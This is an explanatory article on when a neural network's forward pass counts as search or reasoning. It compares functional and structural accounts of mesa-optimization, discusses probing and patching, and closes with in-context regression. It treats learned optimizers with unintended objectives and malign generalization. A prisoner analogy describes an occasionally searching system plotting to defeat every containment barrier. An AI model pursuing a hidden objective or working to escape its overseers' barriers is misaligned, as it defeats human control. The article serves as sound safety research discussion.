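# When a neural network's forward pass counts as search or reasoning: functional and structural accounts

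## What it would mean for a forward pass to search or reason

A forward pass is one run through the fixed series of arithmetic operations that a trained neural network uses to turn an input into an output. The network itself does not change during the pass. Some networks produce in a single pass answers that a person would reach only by weighing options or working through steps. Researchers in machine learning and AI safety disagree about when such a network has searched or reasoned. On a functional account, it has done so if the computation as a whole plays the role of search or reasoning. A structural account requires the network to contain the parts of a search, which an investigator could in principle identify.

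A conventional chess engine chooses a move by trying out continuations, often millions of them, and scoring the positions they lead to. If a neural network instead returns a strong move after a single forward pass, with no engine around it, we can't tell from the move alone whether the network searched. Its weights might store many rules about which moves tend to be good in which sorts of position, in which case nothing during the pass compared the consequences of different moves. Or training might have taught its layers to carry out a small search.

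### What happens in one pass

A network consists of layers. In the simplest design, each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, adds some constants and passes the result through a simple function:

$$h_{l+1} = \varphi(W_l h_l + b_l)$$

Here $h_l$ is the list of numbers, called activations, that enters layer $l$; $W_l$ and $b_l$ are weights set by training; and $\varphi$ is a function such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The activations change with the input, whereas the weights change only in training, when an algorithm (normally gradient descent) adjusts them in small steps to reduce the network's errors. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, keeps a separate list of activations for each position in its input, such as each token (a word or piece of a word). Its attention layers carry information from one position to another.

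In a feedforward network, information moves only forward through the layers, so the number of layers limits how many operations can build on one another. A recurrent network feeds its activations back in and applies the same weights again, so it can perform more sequential steps without more weights. This difference matters for search because trying a move, then a reply, then an answer to that reply takes several steps in sequence. A feedforward network would need separate layers for each stage, since it cannot use a layer twice.

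A language model runs one forward pass for each token it writes, adds the token to its input and runs again. If it writes out its steps before answering, it has made hundreds or thousands of passes, and later passes process those written steps from the first layer up. *llms as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, an essay that describes language models as huge collections of small, shallow computations, treats the single pass as shallow but acknowledges that long written chains of thought allow vastly more serial computation. It raises the concern that everything has to pass through single tokens, which carry very little information. One commenter replied that this understates what a pass can draw on, because attention also gives it the activations at earlier positions. A decision formed in a low layer at one word can therefore influence higher layers at later words without appearing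 in the text. That is right, but such information still only moves upward, through roughly a hundred layers, and only a written token gets back to the first layer. A model's written argument therefore doesn't show what any one pass did, and each pass may have contributed a single easy step.

### The 2019 definition of an optimizer

The structural account takes much of its vocabulary from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, policies, plans or the like for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". On this view, whether a system is an optimizer is "a property of its internal structure", meaning the algorithm it physically runs, "and not a property of its input-output behavior".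 A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because it runs no such search.

Training is an optimizer in this sense, because it searches through possible weights for ones that score well. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer. If the trained network is also an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* being a proposed opposite of *meta*), and they call the criterion by which it selects its outputs its mesa-objective. No one specifies the mesa-objective, so a chess network trained to win might select moves by some internal measure of piece activity that went along with winning in its training games. They distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is the goal an ideal observer would infer from what the system does. Arguably everything has a behavioural objective, even if it is only the trivial goal of doing whatever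 it does.

In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger explained why he defines an optimizer by its internal structure. He wanted to be able to ask how likely a given training process is to produce an optimizer. Many different networks can fit the same training data equally well, and which one results depends on the training process's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to produce some networks (simpler ones, say) rather than others. That tendency acts on internals, so one has to know what an optimizer looks like inside before estimating how often training will produce one. Filan objected that gradient descent mostly selects on behaviour, and that people know far more about behaviour than about internals. Hubinger accepted both points. He did not claim that a behavioural definition is wrong, only that it makes his question very hard to answer. This is a weaker defence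 than the wording of the paper might suggest. The structural definition is useful for a certain kind of forecast, but someone with other questions could reasonably define the word differently.

The paper also offers a reason to expect search in some trained networks. The alternative is a network of heuristics, learned rules that map features of a situation to a response without comparing outcomes. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, one bit for every halving of the set of candidates. Suppose that an environment contains $N$ different situations, each needing its own policy. Training has $P$ bits to spend. It can spend $f(x)$ of them on building a network that itself performs $x$ bits of optimization whenever it runs, and it must spread what is left over all $N$ situations. Each situation then receives

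$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits in total, and the model assumes that training settles on the $x$ that makes this sum largest. If each further bit of run-time search is harder to build than the last, the best $x$ lies where one more bit would cost $N$ bits of training. As the situations multiply, it pays to build more search and tune fewer heuristics. Tic-tac-toe needs no search because simple rules solve it. In chess nearly every game reaches positions that the network has never met, and the paper suggests that an ordinary network trained to play well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search, given reasonable limits on computation.

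The paper presents this as a toy model with questionable assumptions. $x$ can be no larger than the computation available when the network runs, a limit that applies directly to single passes. According to the paper, pressure towards short running times should favour heuristics that training has worked out in advance, while the ability to store and reuse intermediate results, as recurrent networks do, should favour search. A feedforward chess network is therefore under pressure in both directions, and the argument doesn't determine which prevailed.

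A forward pass can contain a search, because engineers have built networks in which it does. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of TreeQN, a game-playing agent that estimates how good each action is partly by running a tree search over its own internal representations of future states. TreeQN's designers built the search in. It is harder to tell whether training produces a search that nobody designed, and how anyone would recognize one, since Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists.

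### Search, look-ahead, planning and reasoning

In the narrow sense, search means producing several candidates, scoring them against an objective and selecting one by its score. A player who considers three moves, judges the position after each and plays the best has searched. Search doesn't have to involve looking ahead, so comparing four train tickets to find the cheapest also counts. The 2019 paper uses the word more loosely. It counts learning algorithms as search, including gradient descent, which normally keeps improving one set of weights instead of choosing among several. A network that improved a single internal guess layer by layer would count as searching in the loose sense but might well not in the narrow one.

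Look-ahead is the use of internal representations of future steps to choose the present one. A chess player who sees that a rook sacrifice forces the king to capture, after which the queen gives mate, has looked ahead even if they considered no other move. Planning also requires representing a sequence of future actions, evaluating that sequence by its predicted consequences, and acting on the result. Hubinger and colleagues describe planning by search when they write about a network that predicts the outcomes of potential plans and looks for those that lead to its target outcome.

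Reasoning in a forward pass means reaching a conclusion through intermediate results that later steps depend on. Unlike search, it doesn't require an objective or candidates. A network asked to name the mother of the author of *Frankenstein* might first identify Mary Shelley internally, then use that result to reach Mary Wollstonecraft. If it had instead stored the whole question with its answer, it could give the same reply without reasoning.

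These differences affect what a finding is evidence for. If researchers discover that a chess network represents the move it will make after its next one, they have evidence of look-ahead. To show search in the narrow sense, they would also have to find moves that the network considered and rejected.

### The two accounts, weak and strong

On the weak form of the functional account, a network searches if it is disposed to answer as a searcher would over a wide enough range of positions. This is close to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, on which treating a thing as an agent is justified when doing so predicts its behaviour well. Hubinger named the intentional stance on AXRP as an example of the behavioural approach he had decided against. The strong form requires internal states with the right causal roles. Something in the network has to carry information about where moves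 lead, and the network's choice has to depend on that information in roughly the way a searcher's choice depends on its estimates. The strong form does not require identifying which activations are the candidates and which do the scoring.

The weak structural account requires the algorithm to contain the parts of a search: representations of alternatives, a process that scores them, and a process that picks by score. These parts may be spread over many layers and share neurons with unrelated computations. The strong structural account also requires them to form a separable optimizer, one that could be extracted or at least given a new objective without changing anything else.

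*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), relies on the strong form. It proposes to make an AI system safe by finding its internal concept of whatever people want it to aim for, finding its internal search process, and rewiring the search to point at that concept. This presupposes a lot, as the comments on the essay show. One commenter distinguished a system that calls a search subroutine on problems it has set itself from a system that is a single search from end to end. He had taken "mesa-optimizer" to mean only the end-to-end kind, because he could not see what mesa-objective a system with a search subroutine would have. The essay's writer had mainly been thinking of the subroutine kind.

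Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a leading chess engine that combines search with many specialized shortcuts for judging whether a move helps to win. If its objective were changed to maximizing the largest number of pawns it ever has, those shortcuts would be useless, along with its entire table of solved endgames. Yet nobody doubts that Stockfish searches. If most of the machinery that makes its search fast depends on its objective, then how easily a trained network can be redirected to a new objective is a poor test of whether it searches at all. It may still be a useful test of whether engineers could control the network.

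The 2019 definition matches the weak structural account. It requires a search under way and a represented objective, so good behaviour alone does not satisfy it, and neither does an internal state that merely has the right influence on the output. But it does not require a module. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a mesa-optimizer is a whole network that implements an optimization process, "not some emergent subagent inside that neural network". The phrase "explicitly represented" slightly favours the strong account, since it suggests that something in particular encodes the objective, but the definition does not require the encoding to sit in one place or be cleanly editable. If researchers examined a chess network's internals and found no self-contained searcher, they would have evidence against the strong structural claim about that network, but the 2019 definition might still apply to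 it.

The strong functional and weak structural accounts are the closest of these positions, and most of the interesting disagreement is between them. For example, a chess network's chosen move might depend on internal information about the position three moves later, even though nobody has found a set of scored alternatives in the network. A defender of the functional account can say that this dependence already performs the function of search. A defender of the structural account will say that the case for search is incomplete, and should add that the scored alternatives may be present in a form that current tools don't detect.

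The usual reason for caring whether a good move came from search is that it may affect how the network handles unfamiliar inputs. *Behavior versus structure*, a short text on agents, holds that agent-like behaviour on some inputs need not carry over to others, but that agent-like structure implies agent-like behaviour in general. The *agent structure problem*, as the Alignment Forum defines it, is the question of whether systems that behave like agents must have such a structure, usually one that includes some search procedure. If they must, the functional and structural accounts would seldom disagree in practice. The claim that structure guarantees general behaviour looks too strong, because a search that relies on a poor model of the game will go wrong in strange positions much as a bad heuristic does. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to give a system coherent objectives,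 but they say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for that. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions the assumptions behind both behavioural and mechanistic approaches to attributing goals to a system.

### How researchers test for it

A behavioural test uses only inputs, outputs and the amount of computation allowed. For chess, a researcher might collect positions in which the natural-looking move loses to a long forced sequence, and count how often the network avoids it in one pass. What such a test can show depends mostly on the choice of inputs. Hubinger described on AXRP a network that learns to solve small mazes, each with a green arrow at the exit. A network that heads for exits and one that heads for green arrows behave identically in all of these mazes, but differently in larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. A behavioural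 test provides evidence and is distinct from the functional account, whose strong form includes claims about internal states that no such test observes directly.

A probe is a small classifier that reads information from a network's activations. The researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activations $h$ at some layer, and labels each input with the fact of interest, for example whether White's king will be in check two moves later. The classifier then learns to predict the label from $h$ alone, often using only a weighted sum of the activations and a threshold. If it does well on new inputs, and better than a probe on an untrained network, the layer carries the information in a form the probe can read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, traces the method's popularity to studies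 of language that tested whether sentence length or grammatical categories could be recovered from a layer. It cautions that the presence of information must be interpreted carefully, since the network may never use it.

An intervention tests what the network uses. The researcher changes, swaps or deletes activations or weights and observes the effect on the output. In activation patching, the researcher copies activations from one run into another. For example, two chess positions, A and B, might differ by one pawn, with the difference making a sacrifice work in A but fail in B. The researcher runs the network on A and saves its activations, then runs it on B, overwriting the activations at one layer and square with those saved from A before the pass continues. If the network gives the sacrifice a probability of 0.8 in A, 0.1 in B and 0.6 in the patched run, the patch has restored $(0.6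 - 0.1)/(0.8 - 0.1)$, or about 71 per cent, of the difference. Repeating this for every layer and square produces a map of where the network carries whatever distinguishes the two positions. The map shows what the output depends on for that pair of inputs. To determine what the activations at a given spot represent, the researcher must choose pairs that differ in only one relevant respect or also use a probe.

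## Imagined systems on which the two accounts disagree

Researchers have to decide what counts as search before they look for it inside a trained network. Imagined systems help because we stipulate how they work, so any remaining disagreement about whether such a system searches is about what "search" means.

### The bottle cap and the thermostat

The bottle cap in the 2019 paper comes from Daniel Filan's earlier *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, which used it against Eliezer Yudkowsky's definition of optimization. Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had defined optimization as reaching an outcome that ranks high in an agent's preferences and would rarely arise by itself. A bottle cap seems to meet this definition because it keeps water where people want it, but it is only a rigid object that someone else designed. Filan conceded that Yudkowsky could exclude the cap because it is simpler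 to describe it as a rigid object than as an optimizer. His second example was his own liver. It is complicated, and he couldn't earn money without it, but it would be absurd to call it an optimizer of his income. Filan holds that whether a system is an agent depends on its mechanism.

Alex Flint, in *The ground of optimization*, agrees about the cap but doesn't look for a mechanism. He defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any of a large set of configurations (the basin of attraction) into a smaller target set, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system includes both what changes and whatever changes it, so here it is the cap, bottle and water together. It fails the test because its starting configurations, with the water inside, are already its target configurations, and because nothing brings a drop back if someone takes it out.

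Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on $(x^2-2)^2$. It begins with a guess, such as $x = 1$, and repeats the step

$$x \leftarrow x - 0.001 \times 4x(x^2 - 2)$$

Suppose someone overwrites $x$ with 3 while the program is running. The next step gives 2.916, and later steps bring the estimate down to 1.41421, the same answer as before. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result after such interference. The basin is limited, since from a negative value the program would settle on $-\sqrt{2}$, but Flint expects every optimizing system to have a limited basin.

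A thermostat together with the room it heats passes the test, since the temperature recovers after someone briefly opens a window. A ball rolling into a valley also passes, though it withstands far fewer kinds of disturbance, and Flint treats the difference as one of degree. A tree passes too, since it will sprout again if someone cuts it at the trunk, but it has no part that does the optimizing while the rest is optimized. Flint thinks it is a mistake to expect optimizing systems in general to have such a part, much as it would be a mistake to ask whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. That counts against the strong structural account, which requires a separable optimizer.

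Flint's definition is harder to apply to a forward pass. He classes a feedforward network that identifies faces as an AI system but not an optimizing system. Yet an image classifier narrows a huge variety of noisy images, layer by layer, to a single label. NicholasKees and janus, in *Searching for Search* (2022), observe that this looks like convergence on a small target, although it isn't what people who worry about internal optimization have in mind. The opposite difficulty came up in the comments on Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control*. A program could minimize $(x-3)^2$ by differentiating it and solving $2(x-3) = 0$. This is plainly optimization, but the program never holds a rough estimate that anyone could disturb. Flint's test works better for a whole game than for a single pass. If someone removes one of a strong chess network's pawns, the network will still usually beat a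 weak opponent, so the network and board together form an optimizing system, whether the network searches or relies on rules.

Demski, an AI safety researcher, wrote his essay in response to the 2019 paper. He divides optimization into selection and control. A selection process can try out any of its options, gets feedback on how good each one is, and only has to get its final output right. Simulated annealing, an algorithm that tries many candidate solutions and gradually settles on a good one, is a selection process. A control process gets a single path through the world, and every step counts. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile that steers by its sensors. The missile may even have a simple model of where its target is, but if it computes its course from a formula, it compares no alternatives. A chess program that searches does both, because it controls a game in which it can't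 take moves back and selects among moves in its own calculations. The definitions therefore let in different systems:

| System | Optimizing system (Flint) | Selection or control (Demski) | Optimizer (2019 definition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap, with bottle and water | No | Neither, in any useful sense | No |
| Thermostat, with its room | Yes | Control | No |
| Tree | Yes | Control | No |
| Missile that steers by formula | Yes | Control | No |
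| Chess program with tree search | Yes | Both | Yes |

Demski is uneasy that the 2019 definition excludes systems that only perform control, because systems seem to him to become agent-like before search appears. The thermostat does not search on either form of the structural account. It does not search on the strong functional account either, but for a different reason. Its sensor carries information only about the present temperature, not about what would happen if the heating came on. On the weak functional account, the verdict depends on how wide a range of situations the account requires, because in the few situations the thermostat faces, it does exactly what a device comparing "heating on" with "heating off" would do.

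Demski also suspects that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. One of the 2019 paper's authors agreed in the comments, and matched selection with the mesa-objective and control with the behavioural objective. A later essay, *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, proposes that the important difference is where the options are. Someone searching a pile for the heaviest rock that does not outweigh a reference weight can compare the rocks on a balance, or enter their masses in a spreadsheet and go down the list. The algorithm is the same, but one version runs on the world and the other on a map of it. A network has no contact with the world between its input and its output, so if a forward pass searches at all, it must search a map. This is why researchers look inside chess networks for representations of future positions.

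### A table that holds every answer

Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of ten, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With seven counters left, a searching program tries each removal. If it takes one or two, the opponent can leave it with four, and every move from four loses. Taking three leaves the opponent with four, so the program takes three. A second program contains a table with ten entries, one for each pile size, and the entry for seven is "take three". The two programs make the same move in every position that can arise.

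In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block uses a table of this kind to argue against the view that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone types to it. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour of typing, so Block imagines that a large team lists all those in which one party's replies are sensible. A simple machine then finds the listed conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next sentence. The machine can respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because any intelligence in its answers is the programmers'. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

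Block anticipates the complaint that he has merely changed the meaning of "intelligent". He replies with the example of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones seems a genius until someone notices his method. So even on our ordinary concept of intelligence, an impressive performance may not show intelligence if it was produced the wrong way. Block would still count Martians with quite different psychological mechanisms from ours as intelligent. His argument requires only that at least one kind of processing, such as lookup, is not enough for intelligence.

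On the weak functional account, the table in the counter game is a searcher, because it is disposed to answer exactly as the searching program does. This is a good reason to reject that account of search. The strong functional account avoids this result, because nothing in the table carries information about what happens after a move. An intervention would show this, since corrupting the table's entry for four counters leaves its answer for seven unchanged, whereas corrupting the searching program's evaluation of four can change what it does at seven. The table does not search on either form of the structural account either. If the table's author worked out the entries by trying moves, that search took place before the game began.

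Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than the nature of its processes showing it. Another reply is that the machine is too large to exist. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $50{,}000^{100} \approx 10^{470}$ different texts of a hundred tokens, and the observable universe contains only around $10^{80}$ atoms. Block foresaw some unease about how much he was assuming to be possible "in principle". But he was asking whether behaviour could *define* intelligence, and an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition. The reply about size is stronger as a point about evidence, because a network of realistic size that gives good answers over a vast range of inputs cannot just be looking them up.

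The argument from size rules out the table, but it doesn't show that the network searches, because the network could be using a rule instead. Search is one way to compress a table. NicholasKees and janus note that a program much shorter than a book of chess openings might find the same moves by examining their consequences. But in the counter game, a third program could divide the number of counters by four and take as many counters as the remainder. With seven counters the remainder is three, so it takes three. (When the remainder is zero, every move loses against good play, so it can make any move.) This rule would work for a pile of a billion counters, for which a table would need a billion entries, and it doesn't compare moves.

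### A lander that steers towards red ground

Matthew Barnett criticised the 2019 definition using an example of a network that follows simple rules. The network learns to land a spacecraft in a simulation where every landing pad is red, although a pad is actually defined by the pair of flags on either side of it. It learns three rules. If there is red ground to the left, it fires the left thruster at 45 per cent and the right one at 50. If the red ground is to the right, it does the reverse, and if the red ground is directly below, it fires both at 35. When the lander is later used in a place with a red crater and a blue landing pad, it guides itself competently to the crater.

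An observer might say that the lander mistook the crater for a pad, or that it had the goal of reaching red ground. Barnett points out that the two descriptions fit equally well, and that the lander made no error about where the red ground was. The lander does not generate landing sites, score them and pick one, so on the structural account it does not search. The strong functional account agrees, because the lander's internal states carry information about where the red ground is now and none about where a given thrust would lead. Yet this is the type of failure described as a risk in the 2019 paper, because the lander's competence carried over to the new setting and its apparent goal turned out to be the wrong one. Barnett therefore prefers to talk about malign generalization, which occurs when a system in new circumstances does something so bad that people would rather it had failed completely.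 Misaligned optimizers would be only one source of it.

A system with three thruster rules can't do much harm, so the real disagreement is about larger systems. Barnett imagines an agent that recognizes which of many situations it is in and runs the routine stored for that situation. Some routines might be very powerful, such as one that proves theorems or one that computes the fastest route to Paris, and these may well search. But if the agent misjudges its situation and runs the wrong routine, the error comes from the outer layer of rules that chose it.

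Hubinger replied that this larger agent is an optimizer whose objective depends on the situation. He found it natural for an objective to come in pieces, and he thought researchers could read a fixed set of conditions from a network without much trouble, since most of the hard work would still be in the search. He worried more about agents whose objective changes in a feedback loop with their own optimization, and he suspected that humans are like this. He accepted that simple systems can go wrong in the way the lander does, but he doubted that a system could become capable enough to pose a serious risk without search, though he said he was uncertain. Barnett answered that one can always invent an objective after the fact. For example, a calculator can be described as maximizing the probability of displaying whatever its code makes it display, but this description adds nothing to the code.

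Barnett is right about the lander. He and Hubinger agree that the larger agent may contain searches, but they disagree about whether its outer rules amount to an objective. This matters in practice for a researcher who has a method for finding a search inside a network and identifying its selection criterion. Using the method on Barnett's agent, the researcher might discover that the route-finder selects short routes but miss the rule that led the agent to go to Paris.

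### A grandmaster with one second to move

A chess grandmaster with one second to choose a move can't work through many variations. They play what looks right, based on years of practice that included a lot of slow calculation. Some researchers have proposed that a network's forward pass works in a similar way. On their view, optimization shaped the grandmaster's snap judgement, which approximates what a longer calculation would have produced, but the grandmaster is not optimizing during that second.

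On the structural account this is correct, as long as the grandmaster really considers only one move. How the grandmaster learned the rules of thumb makes no difference, so someone who had memorized them from a book would be doing the same thing in that second. On the strong functional account, the answer depends on why the grandmaster plays the move, which nobody could tell from watching the game. If the grandmaster recognizes a pattern in which a sacrifice forces mate in five moves, and plays the sacrifice for that reason, then something with the role of look-ahead has taken place, even though the grandmaster skipped the calculation in between. If the pattern prompts only the thought "sacrifice here", the grandmaster is consulting a small version of Block's table.

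The comparison to a player whose instincts derive from calculation fits some networks better than others. It fits chess networks that engineers have trained to imitate the choices of a slower program that searches. A network that learns from ordinary text has no slow calculations of its own to draw on. If it plays chess by rules of thumb, they come from gradient descent, which compared settings of the network's weights rather than chess moves.

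This picture led its proposers to conclude that internal optimization comes in degrees. Human players mix methods, calculating a few moves, dismissing most replies on instinct, and jumping ahead where they know the standard continuation. If networks also mix methods, there is no sharp boundary between those that search and those that don't, and researchers should not expect to find a distinct optimization module. The proposal also predicts that if a language model relies on rules of thumb for each game, it will use different internal circuits to suggest moves in chess and in Go, even though a single search algorithm could in principle handle both.

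At this level of detail, the structural account has trouble distinguishing search from ordinary classification. A typical chess network ends by scoring every possible move, and the software around it plays the move with the highest score. This process includes candidates, scores and a selection, but so does classifying photographs by scoring labels, which few people would call a search. To exclude the classifier, a defender of the structural account has to add that the scores must come from evaluating the candidates against an objective, for instance by working out what each move leads to. That condition concerns what internal states represent and how the output depends on them, so the weak structural account then includes much of what the strong functional account already requires.

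### Humans, and policies that contain a search

Hubinger wanted his mechanistic definition to help predict how optimizers generalize, as well as how often training produces them. On AXRP, he described two networks that behave identically throughout training, one because it pursues an internal objective and the other because it has a collection of heuristics. He said they would behave very differently in new situations. He guessed that most networks at the time of the interview relied on heuristics, and named OpenAI Five, a set of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level, as a likely example. Gradient descent may just have selected a large set of heuristics that win games, even though the agents look as if they are trying to win.

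Even a simple mechanism can be hard to interpret. Filan described a badly written maze program to Hubinger. It has a variable called `my_utility`, which stores the length of a path, and a function called `my_maximizer`, which finds minima because of the programmer's mistake, so the program finds the shortest path. Hubinger answered that short paths are its real objective, and that a researcher whose tools revealed the names but not the code would get the objective backwards. The answer seems right, but it means that an objective counts as "explicitly represented" because of its role in producing the output, so the structural definition has to identify its parts by what they do.

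A more serious objection is that the definition may exclude humans, who are supposed to be the standard example of a mesa-optimizer, with evolution as the base optimizer. Barnett argued that people making a decision usually consider at most three or four options, that most of the effort goes into coming up with those options, and that there is little reason to think the brain compares them against an explicit objective function. If humans are dangerous without being optimizers in the 2019 sense, then people who look only for optimizers may miss dangerous systems. Hubinger maintained on AXRP that humans clearly search and plan some of the time, and may use the results to revise the heuristics they otherwise follow. He considers humans mesa-optimizers, though not central examples, and grants that his definition does not cover every model that might be concerning.

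Another participant in this debate made a similar point with three prisoners. Alice thinks about escape all day. Carol doesn't plan to escape, but she would walk out through an open door. Bob lives much as Carol does, except that he spends an hour a day watching the guards and working on a plan. Bob's temperament is closer to Carol's, but the prison's architect should class him with Alice. If the prison has five barriers and each is 90 per cent reliable, Carol's chance of finding all five open is one in 100,000, whereas Bob will try to make all five fail at once. A system that searches only occasionally can therefore pose most of the risk of one that searches constantly.

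Bob resembles a network that contains an optimizer and calls it as a subroutine, but is not itself an optimizer from end to end. One critic thought that the 2019 definition excludes such networks, even though training would more plausibly produce them than end-to-end optimizers. One of the paper's defenders replied that the search would be learned along with everything else, so the network could use it for any purpose, including prediction as well as action. The critic had already understood this, and said that it didn't affect the distinction between containing an optimizer and being one.

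The distinction affects what a researcher would learn by finding a search. If the whole network is a search, the criterion it selects by is the network's objective, but if the network only contains a search, the criterion may change from one use to the next. Hubinger said something close to this about humans: a person who decides to play Go and then plans their moves is a single optimizer, optimizing for different things at different points. A researcher who found the criterion used on one occasion would then still not know what sets it on others, which is what one would want to know about a powerful system.

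One commenter on Flint's essay preferred to drop the 2019 definition. He usually used "mesa-optimization" to mean that running the network carries out a computation that does reasoning, which is the simplest form of the functional account. The system under discussion was a giant predictive model joined to an interface that can query it. Together they might accomplish a very wide range of tasks, although neither would be an optimizer on its own. The commenter was content to call the whole system an optimizer and saw no need to find one inside it.

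### Search without a list of candidates

Someone who wants to confirm the structural account has to know what the parts of a search would look like. NicholasKees and janus argue that a trained network might not search by listing candidate solutions and evaluating them one by one. Humans seldom search this way, but the algorithms that engineers write do, and people tend to picture those algorithms when they think of search.

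Like the 2019 paper, NicholasKees and janus measure a search in bits, one for each halving of the candidates. Suppose a chess player has 32 legal moves, so that choosing one takes five bits, and the opponent threatens mate. Only four of the moves prevent it. A player who first notices the threat, and then asks what would stop it, has gained three of the five bits without examining any of the 28 losing moves. The player examined a constraint, namely that an acceptable move must deal with the threat. They suggest that a network could search over constraints in this way. Its candidates would then be threats or subgoals, which might not correspond to any move. Constraints are also useful because they carry over from one problem to another. For example, most long trips require booking a flight and getting to an airport, whatever the destination.

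A learned search might also work on a compressed version of the problem. Chess masters memorize positions from real games better than novices do because they treat familiar groups of pieces as single units, and the advantage disappears when the pieces are placed randomly. A search over such units would have fewer options to go through, and a larger share of them would be worth considering. But it would be hard to detect, because the more a network compresses its representations, the fewer regularities an outsider can use to distinguish them from noise.

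The structural account can therefore still hold if researchers find no list of scored moves, but it may be too hard to refute. If the candidates can be threats, groups of pieces or fragments of plans, in a code that nobody can read, it is difficult to name a network that definitely contains no search. NicholasKees and janus admit that transformers may be using "a giant bag of heuristics". But they also offer an expectation that evidence could support, which is that a search serving many different goals should represent its current goal separately from the machinery that uses it, because it has to receive that goal as an input.

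### Predicting what a network will do in new situations

The counter game can also illustrate what people hope to learn by establishing that a system searches. Under the old rules, no test of behaviour could tell the three programs apart. Suppose the rules change so that players may remove one, two or four counters. With five left, the program that uses remainders and the table both still take one, and the opponent wins by taking the remaining four. The searching program, once given the new list of legal moves, takes two, because it finds that a player facing three counters must lose.

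The search adapts because it computes with a description of the game, which someone can change while leaving the rest alone. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* gives the general advantage of a map as being that one can build it before knowing the task and then use it for many tasks. In the comments on *Selection vs Control*, the 2019 author gave a related reason for the paper's focus on selection. Given a very different input, a selector will still choose an output that scores well on its own objective, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working. The author had fairly low confidence in this argument and thought that a system might behave coherently over a very broad range without any selection. A purely behavioural distinction would have been preferable, since behaviour does the damage, but the paper's authors had not been able to find one.

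Barnett's lander shows that this caution was justified. It kept working when it met the red crater because its rules respond to red ground. Anyone who knew the rules could have predicted the landing, and also where the lander would fail, without deciding whether it had a goal. If a ridge stood between the lander and the crater, the lander would fly into the rock because its rules register only left, right and below, whereas a search with an adequate model of the terrain would find a way over.

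The strong functional account therefore supports many predictions. If a chess network's choice of a sacrifice depends on a representation of the mate that follows, the network should reject the sacrifice when a pawn blocks the mate. A prediction about positions with five queens on each side, where few learned patterns apply, needs further evidence that the network has an objective and a process that applies it to whatever moves are available.

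## Transformers that fit a regression while reading the prompt

Large language models can often do a new task after reading a few worked examples in the prompt, although their weights stay fixed. This is called in-context learning. In 2022 several groups proposed that a forward pass does this by fitting a small model to the examples and using that model to answer. If they are right, training can produce a network that itself runs a learning algorithm, and Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as search. The groups tested the proposal on linear regression because it has several well-understood algorithms whose answers are easy to compute.

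The prompt lists pairs of inputs and outputs and ends with a new input:

$$x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots, x_n, y_n, x_{\text{new}}$$

In each prompt, every $y$ follows from its $x$ by the same linear rule, $y = w \cdot x$, where $w$ is a list of weights that the model is not given. The model must predict the $y$ for $x_{\text{new}}$ in one forward pass. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), whose set-up several later papers adopted, uses lists of 20 numbers as inputs and a new random $w$ for every prompt. The model therefore cannot rely on memorized answers and must work out $w$, or something that serves the same purpose, from the prompt. The best possible method for this task is least squares, which picks the $w$ with the smallest total squared error on the examples.

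### How an attention layer can take a gradient step

Suppose that $x$ and $w$ are single numbers. Half the squared error of a candidate $w$ on the examples is

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2$$

Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ improves $w$ by moving it against the slope of $L$:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \sum_i (w x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

If $w$ starts at 0, one step makes it $\eta \sum_i y_i x_i$, and the prediction for the new input is $\eta \sum_i y_i x_i x_{\text{new}}$.

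An attention layer computes a key, a value and a query at each position, multiplying the activations there by a different table of weights for each. To update a position, it multiplies that position's query $q$ by the key $k_i$ at every position $i$, which gives a set of match scores, and adds up the values $v_i$ in proportion to their scores. Standard attention first passes the scores through softmax, a function that makes them positive and makes them sum to one. Linear attention leaves softmax out, so the position receives

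$$P \sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot q)$$

where $P$ is one more table of weights. Now let each example occupy one position, with activations $(x_i, y_i)$, and let the last position hold $(x_{\text{new}}, 0)$. Choose weights so that keys and queries copy the $x$ part, values copy the $y$ part, and $P$ multiplies by $\eta$. The layer then adds $\eta \sum_i y_i x_i x_{\text{new}}$ to the empty slot, which is exactly the prediction after one step of gradient descent. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave this construction for inputs and outputs of any length. (They average the error over the examples, so their $P$ multiplies by $\eta/n$.)

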